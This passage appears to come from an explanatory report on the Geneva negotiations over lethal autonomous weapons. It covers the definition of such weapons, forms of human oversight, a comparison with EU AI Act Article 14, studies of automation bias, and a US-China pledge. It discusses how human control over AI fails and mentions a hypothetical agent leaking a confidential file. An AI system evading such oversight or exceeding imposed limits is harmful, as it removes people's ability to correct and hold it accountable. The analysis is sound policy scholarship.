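These duties depend on each other. A screen that shows only "hostile vehicle, 94%" encourages an operator to approve the strike. One that also shows the image, when it was taken and the civilian vehicles nearby lets the operator check the identification, but only if training has taught them how the system fails. How well people supervise machines even with this help is a separate question.

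Mexico wanted the reference to realistic simulations because tests have to reflect how unpredictable real combat is. A system that recognises lorries on a clear test range may fail when smoke covers them or families have loaded them with furniture. The July draft mentioned realistic and variable environments. In den Bosch said the adopted report contains a broad range of measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life.

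The wording on legal reviews became stronger. In January some observers had complained that the draft only recommended them. Türkiye's closing statement shows that paragraph 37 now used "must", a word Türkiye interpreted narrowly. The threshold for reviewing a modified system was also in dispute. It matters because a series of software updates, each too small to trigger a review, can add up to a different weapon. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant", and Mexico and Belgium were uneasy about "substantial".

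According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report also dropped the references to design and development. The December draft had required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account at those stages as well as in use. Writing for a Dutch research institute, Willemsen (2026) notes in *Human Responsibility and Accountability* that the report places few direct obligations on companies that develop autonomous capabilities. The study he presents recommends continuous legal reviews of modified systems and stronger technical standards. These would help because a commander can shorten a mission but cannot repair a poorly designed target profile in the field.

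### Which systems do the limits reach?

These measures apply only to weapons that meet the definition of LAWS, which the Group called a "characterization". The November 2024 version covered systems that "identify and/or select" targets and engage them (Congressional Research Service, 2025). By December 2025, a system had to identify, select and engage targets to qualify. Requiring identification could narrow the scope, since a government might argue that people had already identified the targets by programming in a description of them. In den Bosch therefore added a subparagraph to the same draft, under which a system still qualifies if a human sets its target parameters. Human Rights Watch welcomed the subparagraph but still had concerns about the word "identify".

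During 2026 the text gained an exception for a specific target or a "specific group of targets" that people had chosen. The exception was meant for systems such as a missile that guides itself after a crew fires it at a particular ship. Bangladesh, Panama and the ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", which would make clear that a human had determined each target in the group. In den Bosch kept his word order because he did not want to treat the members of a group as individual targets.

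The understanding he read out on 4 September rules out the broadest reading of the exception. A weapon sent against a particular column of 12 vehicles falls outside the characterization even if it selects which vehicles to hit, but one sent against any tank in the valley is covered. The understanding does not mention time, which was Ireland's main concern. The column may have driven into a town by the time the weapon arrives. Even then, IHL would apply to the attack, but the measures written for LAWS would not.

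His understanding of "is capable of" widens the scope. A drone that a pilot normally flies is covered if it has a mode in which it can find and attack targets by itself. Ireland had warned that a test based on design would create a loophole. Under such a test, a manufacturer could call the same drone a surveillance aircraft. The adopted wording also requires that the system be capable of causing loss of life. South Korea and Israel had wanted clearer language on this point. In den Bosch said that this requirement must be read together with the subparagraph on effects. A weapon that can kill therefore seems to remain covered when its user sends it against an unoccupied radar.

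The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the wording may now reach too far. Earlier drafts required the weapon and its technology to be functionally integrated, whereas paragraph 25 requires only that they be "operating together". For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without that data. The station was not part of the weapon system under the old wording, but this is less clear under the new wording. In den Bosch had told delegations that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms they understood differently.

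Sari's objection is most convincing for networks. One sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire. Because this combination changes from one attack to the next, nobody can say in advance exactly which equipment makes up the weapon system. Sari adds that, on a literal reading, a component might count as part of the system merely because it could contribute to an attack, and states might then have to review its legality under Additional Protocol I.

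That reading seems too broad, because paragraph 25 attributes the capability to the combination, not to each part. But a reviewer still has to know what to test. A sensor and a launcher may each pass their own tests but still produce false matches when the network connects them for the first time in battle.

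## What does the dispute show about human oversight of AI systems?

In den Bosch's mandate covered only weapons, and he does not appear to have drawn lessons from it for other kinds of AI, though other people have. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues write in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (2024) that the idea of meaningful human control started in the weapons debate and spread to self-driving cars, surgical robots and software that advises on decisions. As with weapons, these systems may act too fast for anyone to intervene, or in ways that even their designers cannot fully explain, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for any harm.

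### Three ways to keep a person in charge

A person can approve each action, supervise the system with the power to stop it, or set limits in advance. If the drone sent to attack lorries on a supply road needs approval, it finds a lorry, sends an officer a picture and waits for the officer to agree. With supervision, it attacks unless the officer watching the pictures stops it. With advance limits, the officer chooses the road, the hours and the type of target, and may learn nothing more until the mission is over.

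Approval requires a radio link and enough time to look properly. Supervision requires the same link and an officer who stays alert through uneventful hours. Limits set in advance require neither, but they depend on a forecast of what the drone will encounter.

The Geneva texts rely mainly on limits set in advance. They could hardly rely on human approval of each target, because a weapon that waits for such approval is not a LAWS. The deactivation clause in the December 2025 draft allows supervision but does not require it, since a self-destruct timer also satisfies the clause. Ireland proposed that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation, which would have moved the text closer to requiring supervision.

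This reliance is understandable in a war where both sides jam radio signals, but it leaves much to the judgement of the person who sets the limits. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut in Ukraine two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The human role in that attack was to choose the area. That may be adequate when soldiers have watched a trench line for days, but not when the area is a village nobody has checked.

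León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher whose argument the Asser Institute presents, thinks the debate focuses too much on control and too little on enforcement when control is absent. In his view, current proposals do not establish who is accountable for weapons that operate without a link to a human operator. Limits set in advance help establish accountability only if someone records who set them and what that person knew.

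### How do the texts compare with the EU AI Act?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the best-known general rule on human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess creditworthiness or help border guards. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This leaves the matter to forums such as the one Robert in den Bosch chaired.

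Under the Act, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

| | Article 14 of the AI Act | Geneva texts |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Mainly the provider, the company that supplies the system | States |
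| Understanding | Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it | December 2025 draft: states ensure that commanders and operators understand the system. Adopted report: it must be possible to understand its use and likely effects |
| Automation bias | Overseers must be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output | December 2025 draft: states take measures against it |
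| Override | Overseers can disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation | No general power to veto a single target |
| Stop | Overseers can interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | December 2025 draft: someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself |

Article 14 is closest to Geneva's final wording on understanding, since both require only that understanding be possible. But another article of the Act obliges organisations using a high-risk system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that buys a well-documented system and has an untrained clerk oversee it would breach that article. The Geneva equivalent is the duty to train commanders and operators, so the strength of that duty matters more than the word "possible" suggests.

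They differ most on override. Article 14 assumes that the system produces an output, such as a score or a recommendation, that somebody can reject before or after it takes effect. An autonomous weapon's output is the attack, which nobody can reverse and, by definition, nobody has to confirm beforehand.

For one type of system the Act goes further and requires approval. When software identifies people remotely by their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, though governments can be exempt in policing, migration and border control if the law considers the requirement disproportionate. So a company may need two people to confirm a face before it turns someone away, while the Geneva texts do not require anyone to confirm a target before a weapon fires. The comparison is a little unfair because the company is not under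 time pressure or attack. But it shows that the Geneva approach follows from the conditions of combat, not from a general view that advance limits are good enough when the stakes are high.

Who has the duty also matters. The Geneva report places few direct duties on companies, as Willemsen notes, but the manufacturer decides what the operator's screen shows and whether a stop command works once the drone is diving. A state can set requirements for both in a purchasing contract, though a small army buying a finished product may have little influence over its design.

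A German parliamentary research paper suggests that the two fields are converging on similar questions. The Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), which does not represent the parliament's own position, considers when a person's part in a decision to use a weapon amounts to effective and legally sufficient control. Its criteria are understanding of the system, predictability, monitoring, an effective means of intervening and clear responsibility. Apart from predictability, these are close to what the AI Act expects of a hospital or a bank. The paper treats swarms and weapons that have lost their data link as special cases, which is sensible because monitoring and intervention fail first there.

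### How well do people supervise machines?

A right to override an AI system does little good if people seldom use it when they should. Two experiments on military decisions suggest this is a problem, although neither tested serving commanders in combat.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put more than 500 people through a simulated drone mission in two experiments. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to decide from memory whether to fire. A robot then gave its advice, and participants could change their decision. The advice was random, and the researchers had told participants that the robot could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about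 50%, the level expected from guessing.

The task was deliberately hard, and someone who is unsure of a memory has some reason to listen to a second opinion. An officer with a clear picture and a minute to study it would probably do better. Still, the warning did not protect the participants. This is a problem for Article 14, which requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Geneva drafts did not specify which measures against that bias would be enough.

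Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. These results are a reason to test how trained operators perform, including on cases where the system is wrong, before assuming that a training requirement has solved the problem. They do not prove that a short course makes operators worse, because the study compared people who already differed in knowledge.

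These findings count most heavily against approval, which looks like the strictest form of oversight. If the officer agrees with nearly everything the drone proposes, approval adds a delay and a record of who approved the action, but little protection. Advance limits reduce this problem because nobody has to judge a stream of proposals under pressure. However, a planner may use another AI system to choose the area and hours, and may trust it too readily.

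### Is a human in the loop enough?

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, argues that having a human in the loop is only a starting point. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* summarises her argument, which concerns public authorities such as tax offices and border agencies. That human can be an engineer who trains the system, an official who reviews each output or someone who can stop it, and these jobs require different things. Officials are often formally accountable for a decision without having the time or understanding to influence it, which Fink describes as setting the human up for failure.

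Her remedy is to decide first what role the person should have. She says people are not good at checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate, but they can listen to the people a decision affects. For example, an official may be unable to recalculate a fraud score but can hear a taxpayer explain that the unusual payment was an inheritance. Fink judges oversight under Article 14 by the overseer's authority, understanding and working environment, and warns against using the overseer as an excuse to relax other safeguards.

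Her argument applies well to part of the Geneva dispute. The chain of command identifies an officer who must answer for an attack, but if the system is neither traceable nor explainable, that officer may be unable to say why it happened. The listening role is harder to apply, because nobody under attack gets a hearing. The nearest equivalent is a soldier trying to surrender, which the ICRC doubts a machine can recognise. A person watching might notice the attempt, but a limit set the day before would not help.

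Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, is more optimistic. According to the Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (2026), she examines the regulatory strengths of the US military and the European Union, along with recent apparent failures, and concludes that meaningful human oversight is achievable. She wants people to create and safeguard the rules that govern AI in international security.

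Fink and Bryson disagree less than it seems, because Fink is mostly concerned with what an individual can do at a desk and Bryson with whether institutions can govern the technology. An army could control its weapons well by refusing to buy unreliable ones, testing the rest and restricting where they operate, even if its operators are mediocre at spotting errors on a screen. Abbink and colleagues add that more human control is not always safer, since a self-driving car, for example, cannot be drunk. The experiments support Fink's doubts about reviewers but do not refute Bryson, because they did not test an institution with all its safeguards in place.

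### What did the United States and China agree in Shenzhen?

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Review Conference in Geneva. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of the commitment. Bessent first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI", or super intelligence, the administration's term for AI. He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

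The broadest of these promises would cover a single drone choosing a single lorry, but the narrower ones might not, because one strike is hardly a major operation. Being "involved" also requires little, since a general who orders an offensive is involved in it even if autonomous weapons then select every target. The commitment as Bessent described it is therefore compatible with all three forms of oversight. It does not mention judging whether an attack is lawful, which is people's main role in the Geneva text.

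China's published accounts do not mention a military agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), includes the same remark and adds that Trump mentioned super intelligence as an area for cooperation. Trump also warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

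The two governments can put such things in writing when they want to. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. A narrower precedent came in November 2024, when the White House announced that President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed not to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, as The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. That commitment specifies a weapon and a decision, so it is at least clear what would break it.

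Bessent's account is therefore decent evidence that the US government wants to be seen supporting human involvement, but it only weakly suggests that a shared rule exists. On the day of the interview, American diplomats in Geneva were still resisting a mandate to negotiate a binding rule.

### Can the same approach work for civilian AI?

Weapons rules have an advantage in that the Geneva texts can explain what human judgement is for by referring to international humanitarian law. Governments disagree about how to apply proportionality, but they all accept that an attacker must respect it. An officer setting limits for a drone therefore knows to ask whether attacks within those limits will be lawful.

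Some civilian systems have a comparable standard. A bank can check its credit model against discrimination law, and a hospital can compare a dosing system with clinical guidelines. A general-purpose AI agent, which might write letters, negotiate with suppliers and book travel in one afternoon, has no single standard. Laws on fraud and privacy prohibit some conduct, but they do not specify how hard the agent should bargain or whether a slightly misleading letter is acceptable. Without a standard for these choices, the person in charge decides what counts as "appropriate human control" by personal preference.

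General systems are also harder to limit. A drone has a range, a battery and a fixed number of munitions, and a commander can draw its search area on a map. An agent with internet access has no comparable built-in limits, so its owner has to impose them, for example by capping its spending at €500 and blocking access to the payroll. Like a cap on the number of attacks, a spending cap only limits the damage, and it doesn't limit harm that involves no spending, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong client.

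In other respects civilian oversight is easier. The data link usually works, a company can keep complete logs without the risk that an enemy will capture them, and many actions can be reversed. A bank can let a system decide small loans, have staff re-examine a random sample each week and reopen the cases the system got wrong. An army usually cannot act first and correct mistakes later. Copying Geneva's reliance on advance limits would be a mistake where a bank or hospital can use both limits and review. Relying on advance limits makes more sense where the system acts too fast for people to follow and the result is hard to undo, as with software that can shut down part of an electricity grid.
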